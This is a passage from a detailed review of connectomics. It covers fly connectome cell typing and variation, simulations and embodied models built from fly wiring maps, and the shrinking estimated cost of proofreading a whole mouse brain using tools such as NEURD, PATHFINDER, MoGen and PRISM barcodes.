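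The first comparison exposed problems with the hemibrain's cell type labels. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, looked for the hemibrain's 5,235 shape-based types in FlyWire. They expected 99 per cent of hemibrain neurons to have a close match in shape, but they could clearly identify only 56 per cent of the types. They had to merge or split another 13 per cent and could not reliably find the remaining 32 per cent. Often the hemibrain team had divided a continuous range of similar cells in a way that could not be reproduced in a second animal.

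Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition, in which a cell type is a group of cells that resemble a group in another brain more closely than they resemble any other cells in their own. Researchers cannot apply this definition with only one map, however carefully they proofread it.

The labels have become more stable since then. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to types from earlier maps and revised the types of only about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons in the process. Bates and colleagues linked 147,846 BANC neurons to existing labels. The standard program for comparing shapes ranked the right type first for 66 per cent of neurons in the central brain, 28 per cent in the nerve cord and only 20 per cent in the optic lobes. People reviewed the matches for 118,380 neurons, and a second program, which also compared connections, labelled most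 of the rest.

A closer check of 1,000 matched neurons suggested that about 7 per cent of BANC's labels are wrong. Most of those mistakes came from incomplete proofreading, and the wrong label was usually for a similar type of neuron. Labelling also helps improve the reconstruction, because a neuron that matches nothing in an earlier map may have a missing branch or an extra one.

### Differences between flies

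Schlegel and colleagues also used the shared labels to examine how far one fly's wiring represents the species. They compared the hemibrain with the left and right halves of FlyWire and found that 53 per cent of the hemibrain's connections between cell types also appeared in FlyWire. The two halves of FlyWire, which come from the same brain, shared only about 60 per cent, so most of the inconsistency has little to do with comparing different individuals.

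As in the roundworm, mostly the weak connections vary. A connection of more than ten synapses appeared in the other brain halves over 90 per cent of the time. These connections make up only 16 per cent of the total but contain about 79 per cent of the synapses. Their strength is less predictable than their presence. Among hemibrain connections with 30 synapses, a quarter had fewer than 13 in FlyWire.

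Some of this variation comes from the mapping. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of missed synapses, false detections and unattached twigs, and found that about 65 per cent of the differences in connection strength between FlyWire's two halves fell within the range these errors could produce. They advise against treating a difference of 30 per cent or less as meaningful.

Other differences are too large to be mistakes. FlyWire's fly had about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, while the hemibrain's fly had 1,917 on the side mapped. In the left half of FlyWire's brain, a large bundle of visual fibres passes around the wrong side of a neighbouring structure but still reaches its usual targets.

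Berg and colleagues used the male map to compare the sexes and found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only the male has and 69 that only females have. The types that differ or occur in only one sex make up 4.8 per cent of the male's central brain and 2.4 per cent of the female's. With only one male brain, it is hard to rule out that a few of these differences are individual variation rather than differences between the sexes.

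The BANC team recorded their fly's turning preference in a maze before dissecting it. The fly turned right in 70 per cent of 582 choices, a stronger preference than in about 97 per cent of the flies they tested. Finding out whether its wiring explains this preference would require maps of other flies with known turning habits.

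## What the fly connectome predicts and what it leaves out

In 2012 Anthony Movshon complained that the roundworm's connectome had by itself explained nothing. The fly maps offer a better test of that complaint because they contain some complete circuits from sense organ to motor neuron and include predicted neurotransmitters, which the worm's diagram lacked. Since 2024 several groups have built working models from the maps and compared those models with living flies.

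### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain using one of the simplest models of a neuron. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. A spike from an excitatory neuron raises the voltage of its partners and a spike from an inhibitory neuron lowers it, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The voltage then leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike of its own and starts again from −52. With *v* for the voltage above rest, *g* for the incoming drive (both in millivolts) and time in milliseconds:

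d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*)/20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

An arriving spike adds 0.275 to *g* for each synapse in the connection, or subtracts 0.275 if the sending neuron is inhibitory. By these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if the connection has at least about 160 synapses. Most connections have far fewer, so a neuron usually fires only when many spikes arrive close together.

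Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier recordings and models and adjusted only the 0.275. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the model with the BANC map, reports that this value was chosen so that sugar would activate MN9. MN9 is the motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. The response to sugar is therefore partly built in, although it also needs the right wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only one simulation out of 100. One constant can't specify which of 127,400 neurons matter for feeding, so checking the model's other predictions is a real test of the model.

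The largest test was a screen of 106 cell types in the feeding region. The researchers engineered flies so that light would activate one cell type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four lifted it. Overall accuracy overstates the model's success, because always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. The more impressive result is that the model identified ten of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

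Some predictions were new to biologists. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to block its response to strong sugar. When the researchers activated the neurons in living flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar.

The model also did well on a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch sensors connect to the same neuron, aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that aBN1 would respond strongly only to the first group, and recordings confirmed this. Someone looking only at the synapse counts would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's input, but the researchers had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

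Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91 per cent were right. Excluding the screen, which had many easy negatives, 84 per cent were right. This is evidence against the view that a connectome gives no understanding of function, at least for short pathways from a sense organ to a motor neuron.

### Training the unknown properties

A model of vision needs more than one constant, because detecting motion depends on timing and different cells respond at different speeds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and used machine learning to find the properties missing from the map.

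Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in repeating columns like the real cells behind the eye. It has only 734 free parameters, because all neurons of one type share the same properties. The parameters are a resting voltage and a response speed for each type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million connection weights.

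The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in video clips. A small second network converted its activity into an estimate, but received only one instant of that activity at a time, so it could not detect motion on its own. The training used no recordings from real neurons. The researchers repeated the training 50 times, kept the ten models that did best on the task, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

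Some cells behind the eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists had already established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that their main input cells do not.

To find out where this success came from, the researchers removed parts of the method. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the network predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well, but did poorly on the direction of motion. A network trained using only the connections between cell types, without those between individual cells, also made poor predictions. Predicting the direction of motion therefore required both a detailed map and knowledge of what the circuit is for. Biologists already knew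 that these cells detect motion, but they could not use this method on a part of the brain whose task is unknown.

The 50 models had the same wiring and were trained on the same task, but they did not all reach the same solution. T4c cells in real flies respond to upward motion. In the models, they preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and neither in a third. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the downward group's error was less than half a per cent higher, at 5.316. In real flies, the input cell Mi4 prefers brightening and the input cell Mi9 prefers dimming, but these preferences were swapped in the downward models. A single measurement of the direction T4c prefers is enough to rule out the wrong models, and the remaining models also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

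### Same wiring, different behaviour

A network of two neurons shows why wiring alone may not determine behaviour. Suppose the neurons excite each other, and each passes on half of the activity it receives. A pulse of strength 1 shrinks to ½, then ¼, and soon dies away. If each neuron instead passes on everything it receives, the wiring diagram stays the same, but the pulse circulates indefinitely and the pair can store a memory.

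Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network stands in for a brain. The student network has the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. The researchers recorded some of the teacher's neurons, adjusted the student's single-neuron properties until it reproduced those recordings, and checked whether the student's other neurons also matched the teacher's. They based two of the teachers on real connectomes, one of a fly larva's movement circuit and one of the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

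The wiring alone often did not determine the activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory, Beiran explains that this can be true even of networks that perform a specific task, as it was for the T4c cells. But with recordings from a small number of neurons, the student could predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. Without the wiring, these predictions failed.

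The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on how many neurons there are. The cells that track a fly's heading, for example, jointly represent one angle, so recording a few of them reveals a lot about the rest. In the two-neuron example, a recording from either cell would show whether the pulse dies away, and the wiring would then show what the other cell is doing. Without the wiring, the recording could not be used to infer the other cell's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons are most worth recording.

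This result is encouraging for anyone who has a connectome but can record only some of its neurons. But it may not hold as well for real brains, because the teacher was a simulation and the student had the teacher's exact wiring. No fly map is that accurate, and a real brain also uses signals that neither network included.

### The influence score

Simulating spikes is a slow way to estimate how every neuron might affect every other, since the BANC map has about 24 billion such pairs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* introduces a faster calculation, the influence score, which treats each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each connection's weight is its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses.

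Suppose neuron A supplies 20 of B's 100 input synapses and 3 of C's 60, and B supplies 30 of C's 60. The weights are then 0.2 from A to B, 0.05 from A to C and 0.5 from B to C. With a steady signal of 1 injected into A, the activity settles at:

B = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

C = (0.05 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.15

Two thirds of A's influence on C passes through B, and looking only at the direct connection between A and C would miss it. The BANC team then takes the logarithm of the result and adds a constant so that no score is negative. On this scale, the score falls roughly linearly as the number of connections separating the two neurons increases.

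The score does not distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections. If B is inhibitory, the signal reaching C is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so A suppresses C, but the score stays the same. The calculation also passes on even the weakest signals, while a real neuron may not respond to them. When Minnick and colleagues simulated spikes in the same map and activated 24 regions one at a time, 334 pairs of different regions shared synapses but only 139 showed a clear response. The BANC team warns that the scores do not demonstrate functional connections and are "no substitute for experiments".

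The team used the scores to study how the fly's nervous system organises behaviour, and found evidence of many local feedback loops rather than a central chain of command running from the senses through the brain to the muscles. The neurons that control a body part's muscles or glands get their strongest sensory influence from sensors in the same part. About 1,300 neurons descending from the brain and 1,800 ascending from the nerve cord link these loops into groups associated with behaviours such as escape, feeding and walking. A single one of these neurons is often in a position to influence several body parts, along with the hormones or organs that support the movement. The regions for learning and navigation appear to supervise these circuits without being essential for action.

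This would have been very difficult to find by recording from one neuron at a time, but it is still an inference from the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, made a narrower inference of the same kind, that six cell types behind the eye help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. An experimenter can test that by recording from those cells, but it is less obvious which experiment would settle whether the whole nervous system is a set of supervised loops.

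### What the map does not record

Minnick and colleagues ran the BANC map as a simulation with almost no adjustment to see where it would fail. They kept the constants from Shiu's model, wrote down in advance what would count as a pass, and stimulated 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known. Seven passed. A pathway generally passed if it supplied about 2 per cent or more of the target neuron's input synapses. Several of the other eight failed because of something the map does not record.

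The clearest case is the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. In the model, the sight of an approaching object correctly activated the giant fibre, but the giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for the jump. The giant fibre has only 13 chemical synapses onto that motor neuron, about 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input. In a real fly, most of the signal probably passes through gap junctions, which the map lacks. When the researchers added a connection by hand to represent them, the motor neuron responded.

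The model also leaves out the firing that real neurons often do without being stimulated. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them before then has no effect. This probably explains one of the failures in Shiu and colleagues' feeding tests. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting a neuron that suppresses the feeding pathway. In the model that neuron was already silent, so activating Phantom had no effect.

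The same problem affects steering. DNa02 turns a living fly towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. In the silent model it could only increase leg activity, which turned the simulated body the wrong way. When every neuron received random background input, DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, as in the animal. DNa02 and another steering neuron still count among the seven passes out of 15 because the test only required more leg activity on the stimulated side, so that score is generous.

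The model's worst failure was in the sense of smell, and was caused by connection strengths and signs. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which store smell memories. In the model, each of two odours activated 68 per cent of them, mostly the same cells. Once started, the cells kept firing without any odour.

One cause was that APL, a large neuron that inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies, excited them in the model because software had misidentified its neurotransmitter. APL has nearly 23,000 synapses onto Kenyon cells, so this one mistake had a large effect. The bigger problem was that the model gave full strength to the synapses of a class of excitatory neurons at an earlier stage of the smell pathway. When the researchers reduced these synapses to 15 per cent of that strength, a median of 6.8 per cent of Kenyon cells responded to an odour. The map does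 not provide the 15 per cent value, so they chose it to make the model behave like a real fly.

Some signals bypass synapses, as the worm's signal atlas had shown. Usnea, another feeding neuron in Shiu and colleagues' tests, strongly affects living flies but had little effect in the model. The researchers suspected that it works through neuropeptides. When they disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been switched off.

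A connectome also records a single moment in one animal's life, so it doesn't show how the animal changes. Thirst makes a fly extend its proboscis to water, and learning weakens synapses from Kenyon cells. Minnick and colleagues imitated learning with their own rule, which weakened some of those synapses if the Kenyon cells were active when a punishment signal arrived. Simulated flies trained this way with an odour turned away from it, but punishment without the odour had almost the same effect because most Kenyon cells were firing anyway. Only the version with the synapses reduced to 15 per cent learned to avoid the odour specifically. A faulty connection strength several steps earlier in the circuit can therefore make a model get learning wrong.

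### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. The company's video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The simulated brain is mainly a model that Philip Shiu, a member of the team, published with colleagues in 2024. It determines how taste and touch signals reach a few output neurons. People chose by hand how those neurons control the body, so that activity in one sets the forward speed and activity in two others steers.

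Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Eon says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. It compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

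Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic movement proves little. They used a roundworm's connectome to control a virtual fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and a trained network, called a decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The decoder had learned to produce walking by using the worm's neurons as a source of varied activity. The researchers argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they did not report testing one. eLife published the paper in August with an editors' assessment that called the evidence solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

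Their objection also applies to simulations that use the right animal. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave an artificial network the same wiring as the fly's connectome and trained it to control a fly's body. This method may be useful for designing controllers, but success at walking is weak evidence about how a fly walks, because training can make up for wiring that is irrelevant or wrong. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, address that question more directly by simulating the wiring to find a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. Experimenters can look for this circuit in real flies.

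After the male fly's map came out, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and concluded that most demonstrations with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song, did not generalise to others and made little use of visual input.

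Minnick and colleagues put the BANC network in a virtual body without any training. Two fixed rules connect the brain to the body. The simulated fly found 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled the brain's connections and kept the same rules, it found 18 per cent. When they replayed the intact fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, without sensory feedback, it found 2 per cent.

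| Simulated fly | What the wiring contributed | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | Which output neurons respond to taste and touch | Hand-chosen links to the body and trained movements |
| Jin and colleagues | The layout of the network | Training to control the body |
| Brunton and colleagues | Varied activity, from a worm | A trained decoder that moves the legs |
| Minnick and colleagues | How strongly an odour attracts the fly, and how hard the legs work | A rule for the direction of turns, and the pattern of steps |

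The comparison with the shuffled brain is the best evidence in this group that the real wiring matters, but the wiring did less than one might infer from the 95 per cent. One of the hand-written rules sets the direction of the turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The brain's main contribution to steering is a number that sets how strongly the fly turns towards the odour, which was about 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

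In a simpler arena with three odour sources, Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the region that contains the Kenyon cells and produces this number. The fly then found none of the sources. When they fixed the number at 1.44, the fly found all three every time, still without a mushroom body, so a constant could replace the mushroom body in this task. The fly with shuffled wiring found 2.55 sources on average. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

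## The mouse brain: how far automation can cut the cost of correction

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. Proofreading them all would take 17,500 person-years if each took half an hour, the average for a fly neuron. The real figure is probably higher, because mouse neurons are longer and their fibres are harder to follow. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain down to its synapses, so forecasts of the cost are based on much smaller pieces of brain.

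### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something neuroscientists could not hope for. The New York Times (2025) reports that the American government began a $100 million project in 2016 to map a piece of mouse brain of that size. The project, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), published its results in April 2025.

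*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers made the map. They used a mouse engineered so that its excitatory neurons glow when active. They held its head still, let it walk on a treadmill and showed it film clips and artificial patterns while they recorded about 76,000 neurons. Then they removed the tissue and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock so they could stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months. Software traced the cells and found 524 million synapses, and the researchers matched many of the recorded neurons to cells in the images.

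The software did well on dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Of the incoming synapses it assigned to neurons, 99 per cent were assigned to the right one. It did much worse on axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, particularly the thin axons of excitatory neurons. The longest excitatory axon that proofreaders traced runs 18.9 millimetres inside this small block. A neuron in the fly's central brain has, on average, about 2 millimetres of fibre in total.

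Proofreaders have therefore corrected only a small part of the map. They removed the merge errors from the axons of 1,433 of its 84,035 separate neurons, and extended those axons to varying degrees. For the study of function, they traced 85 excitatory neurons to their full extent, about one in a thousand. An axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, so one axon can take from a day to two and a half weeks.

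### What the recordings added

A map with so few finished neurons is still useful, because a single corrected axon has hundreds or thousands of synapses. The reconstructions of the receiving dendrites are already mostly correct, so researchers can identify the receiving cell for 60 to 95 per cent of those synapses without further proofreading. They can therefore correct only the axons that matter for their question.

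Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map this way to test the old idea that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Earlier studies had found this mostly within small patches of cortex. Ding and colleagues took 148 recorded neurons with proofread axons and the 4,811 recorded neurons that receive their signals. Because an axon can only form a synapse with a cell it passes, they compared these connected neurons with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without forming a synapse, and with others in the same region that the axon never came near.

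The connected neurons responded most like the source neuron, those its axon passed near without connecting to responded less like it, and those out of its reach least. This held both within and between visual areas. The researchers then used a neural network trained to predict each cell's response to video, which let them separate what a cell responds to from where in the visual field it responds. (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model of this kind for the same mouse.) Axons tended to run near cells that were similar to the source neuron in either respect. Among the cells within reach, they formed more synapses with those that responded to similar features, but generally not with those that responded to similar locations.

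Neither the wiring nor the recordings could have shown this alone. But all the data come from one mouse, and the rule is only a tendency. For example, neurons with more similar responses also had larger synapses, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size.

### The estimate for a whole brain

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical research charity, estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain with the technology of the time might take 100,000 person-years. It recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but only if researchers first reduce that labour. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the report puts the cost of imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and the cost of proofreading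 at $7–21 billion, at least 23 times as much.

Spread over 70 million neurons, this is just under three hours and $100–300 each. The time is similar to the 3.5-plus hours per neuron that experts spent correcting a cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original roundworm map to about $100, the low end of the range above, in recent work on larval zebrafish.

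Three hours is still much less than the days or weeks that a MICrONS axon can take to proofread. This may be partly because more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that should need less work. But the MICrONS axons stop at the edge of the block, and in a whole brain proofreaders would have to follow them to the end. Wellcome's estimate isn't obviously too high for 2023.

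### Rules about shape

NEURD, a program developed with the MICrONS data, looks for merge errors by checking whether a neuron has a believable shape (Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*). It first turns each neuron into a tree, with the cell body as the root and each unbranched stretch of fibre as a segment. It records each segment's width, its synapses and the angle at which it leaves the previous segment. It then applies rules written by biologists. For example, a dendrite should not suddenly change width, and an axon branch should not double back sharply towards the cell body. When a segment breaks a rule, NEURD cuts it off along with everything beyond it and returns the piece to the pool of loose fragments.

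The researchers compared NEURD's results with manual proofreading. Before any correction, the axons of 122 excitatory neurons had 3,636 correct synapses and 24,754 that belonged to other cells, so 13 per cent were correct. NEURD removed all but 324 of the wrong synapses, but it also removed 1,420 correct ones. That left 2,216 correct synapses, or 87 per cent of the remaining total.

This trade-off is worthwhile for many purposes. The uncorrected map showed more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses, and NEURD identified about 97 per cent of those pairs as merge errors, so a study of such strong connections in the raw map would have examined mostly errors. The team used the rules that agreed with human proofreaders 95 to 99 per cent of the time to make nearly 150,000 edits without checking each one. For the harder job of separating whole neurons that the software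 had joined, people decided whether to make the cuts NEURD suggested, and they worked more than three times as fast with its help.

NEURD only removes things, though. It does not extend axons, which is the most time-consuming part of proofreading according to Bae and colleagues.

### Learning from the proofreaders' decisions

Autoproof, from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, addresses the opposite mistake, the split error. Its developers tested it on the male fly, not a mouse. In one common routine, the segmentation software flags places where two fragments might belong together, and a proofreader accepts or rejects each proposal. Most proposals are wrong, so proofreaders spend most of this time rejecting them.

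In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 40,000 of these decisions. The network receives the image around the proposed join and the outlines of the two fragments. In a fuller version, the researchers combined its score with two others, one based on the fragments' overall shape and one on whether the fragments share synaptic partners. They then tested it on 20,000 decisions not used in training.

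About 200 of every 1,000 proposals are real joins. If the program is set to find 90 per cent of the real joins, about 90 per cent of the proposals it selects are right, so it selects about 200, of which 180 are real. A proofreader who checks only those 200 does a fifth of the work and gets nine tenths of the real joins. The proofreader also rejects the program's wrong selections, so they never reach the map.

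The 80 per cent saving applies to only one proofreading routine. People still have to deal with merge errors and with fragments for which the software has no good proposal. In the male fly, Autoproof examined about a million fragments and attached 200,000 of them, which raised the share of synapses with both cells identified by only 1.3 percentage points. The researchers had not yet tested whether a network trained on one brain works on another, as a mouse project would need it to at the start.

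### PATHFINDER and synthetic neurons

PATHFINDER, which researchers at Google and Janelia introduced in 2025, is the most promising software for mouse tissue so far. It starts with a cautious segmentation that leaves neurons in many pieces, then searches for the best way to put them together. For each candidate combination, a network called SHAPE takes thousands of points scattered over the surface of the combined piece and estimates whether a real neuron could have that shape. The researchers trained it with proofread axons as good examples and pairs of axons they had deliberately joined as bad ones.

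The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. They reported about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method made, and up to 84 times the proofreading throughput assumed in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. An 84-fold gain would reduce Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years to about 1,200, but this is the best case and comes from a small, carefully imaged sample.

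The number of proofread axons available for training limits SHAPE's accuracy. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *MoGen* by generating artificial axons. Their model starts with 8,192 randomly scattered points and has learned which way to move each one, step by step, until they form the surface of a short piece of neuron. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that human experts could not tell these pieces from real ones.

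To improve SHAPE, the team trained a version of MoGen on the bad examples, because wrongly joined neurons are more varied than real ones. This version produced 126 million artificial mistakes. Replacing a tenth of SHAPE's bad examples with these worked best, and larger shares gave worse results. PATHFINDER's errors fell 4.4 per cent, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this would save up to 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

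### From 100,000 person-years to 3,600

The estimate for MoGen implies a total. If the labour saved is proportional to the errors removed, 157 person-years is 4.4 per cent of all the proofreading, so the whole job would take:

157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

The 3,600 is about a twenty-eighth of Wellcome's 100,000, mainly because the two estimates have different starting points. Wellcome estimated the labour needed with the software of 2023, while MoGen's 4.4 per cent reduction applies to the work that remains after PATHFINDER has removed most of the errors. The 28-fold difference is also within the gain of up to 84 times that PATHFINDER's developers reported.

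The assumption of proportionality could be wrong. MoGen mainly reduced merge errors, which usually take longer to repair than splits. It may therefore cut repair time by more than 4.4 per cent, and the total would then be below 3,600.

A bigger uncertainty is how long each correction takes. Rieger and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of fibre, and that the whole brain is 500 times larger. Suppose there are 4 kilometres per cubic millimetre everywhere. At PATHFINDER's 0.79 errors per millimetre, the brain would then contain about 1.6 billion errors. The labour depends heavily on how fast people can correct them:

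| Speed of correction | Time per error | Person-years for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed implied by a total of 3,600 person-years | 16 seconds | 3,600 |
| Average edit in the FlyWire fly map | 79 seconds | 17,000 |
| Extending axons in MICrONS | 4–6 minutes | 53,000–79,000 |

These are rough figures, and parts of the brain may contain less fibre than the cortex does. Proofreaders could also skip errors that affect few synapses, as they did in the fly. Still, correcting an error in 16 seconds might be realistic if software finds it and proposes a repair for a person to approve, but not if the person has to find the error. Bringing the total down from 100,000 to 3,600 would require much faster correction tools as well as fewer errors, and PATHFINDER would have to work as well across a whole brain as it did on the test sample.

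### Barcodes

All these programs are designed to extract more from the same grey images. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, wants to change the images, because touching fibres are easier to tell apart when they have different colours. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, announced a method called PRISM that gives each neuron something like a colour of its own.

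In *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) describe the first full test. They made 18 variants of a protein that spreads throughout a cell, and put the gene for each into a virus. When they injected the mixture into a mouse's brain, each neuron was infected by a random selection of the viruses and made the corresponding proteins, usually three to six, which together form the cell's barcode. With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes.

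To read the barcodes, the researchers soaked slices of the brain in a swelling gel that stretched the tissue to five times its size. An ordinary light microscope could then resolve details that usually require an electron microscope. They stained the tissue for a few proteins, photographed it, washed out the stain and repeated this seven times. The segmentation software used the barcodes first to separate neighbouring cells and then to rejoin pieces with matching barcodes. The second step works even across a gap where tissue is damaged or missing, which tracing along the fibre cannot do.

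With the barcodes, software could trace a neuron eight times as far before making an error. The comparison was with the same kind of light-microscope image without barcodes, so it doesn't show whether PRISM is better or worse than electron microscopy with PATHFINDER. The result also applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled.

The test covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where 80 per cent of the cells had a barcode that no other cell shared. A whole brain would be much harder, because 70 million neurons would have to share 262,143 barcodes, or about 267 neurons per barcode if they were distributed equally. Doubling the number of proteins to 36 would raise the number of possible barcodes to nearly 69 billion, and E11 Bio hopes to do something like this. Until then, software will have to use shape and position to tell apart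 neurons that share a barcode.

### Who forecasts $30 million

The lowest forecasts assume that barcodes will make nearly all proofreading unnecessary. Payne predicted in December 2024 that the cost of a mouse connectome could fall 100-fold within five years. Marblestone and Payne went further in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), projecting a cost of about $30 million in the near future.

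| Forecast | Cost | Human proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | $7–21 billion, plus imaging | About 100,000 person-years |
| Payne, 2024 | A hundredth of earlier estimates, so roughly $70–210 million | Only unusual cases |
| Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | About $30 million | Very little |

Each forecaster has some stake in the answer. Connectome researchers wrote Wellcome's report, and several of them helped to make the fly maps. They would like a mouse project to be funded, and a huge proofreading bill supports their call to invest in better technology first. But a price of up to $21 billion would put off most funders, so it is hard to see the estimate as a sales pitch.

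Marblestone and Payne have a more direct interest, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind it. They disclose both affiliations in their essay, where they ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five brains with techniques like E11 Bio's. They want to map two mice, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, chosen for their contrasting social behaviour, and argue that the animals' reward circuits could help in designing safer AI. The budget works out at $30 million a brain, including equipment.

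Their description of the older methods is hard to reconcile with Wellcome's. They say proofreading would have taken "hundreds of person years", where Wellcome estimates 100,000, and that a connectome was once projected to cost a billion dollars. Using these lower figures as the baseline makes the proposed improvement look much easier than it is.

The $30 million forecast leaves very little money for human proofreading. Wellcome's lower cost implies about $70,000 per person-year of proofreading, so the entire $30 million would pay for about 430 person-years, with nothing left for microscopes or computing. Proofreading would have to fall well below an eighth of even the 3,600 person-years implied by MoGen. Payne also mentions that later connectomes might cost as little as $10 million each, citing an essay by Sam Rodriques, one of PRISM's developers. The essay's title includes the condition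 "if it eliminates proofreading".

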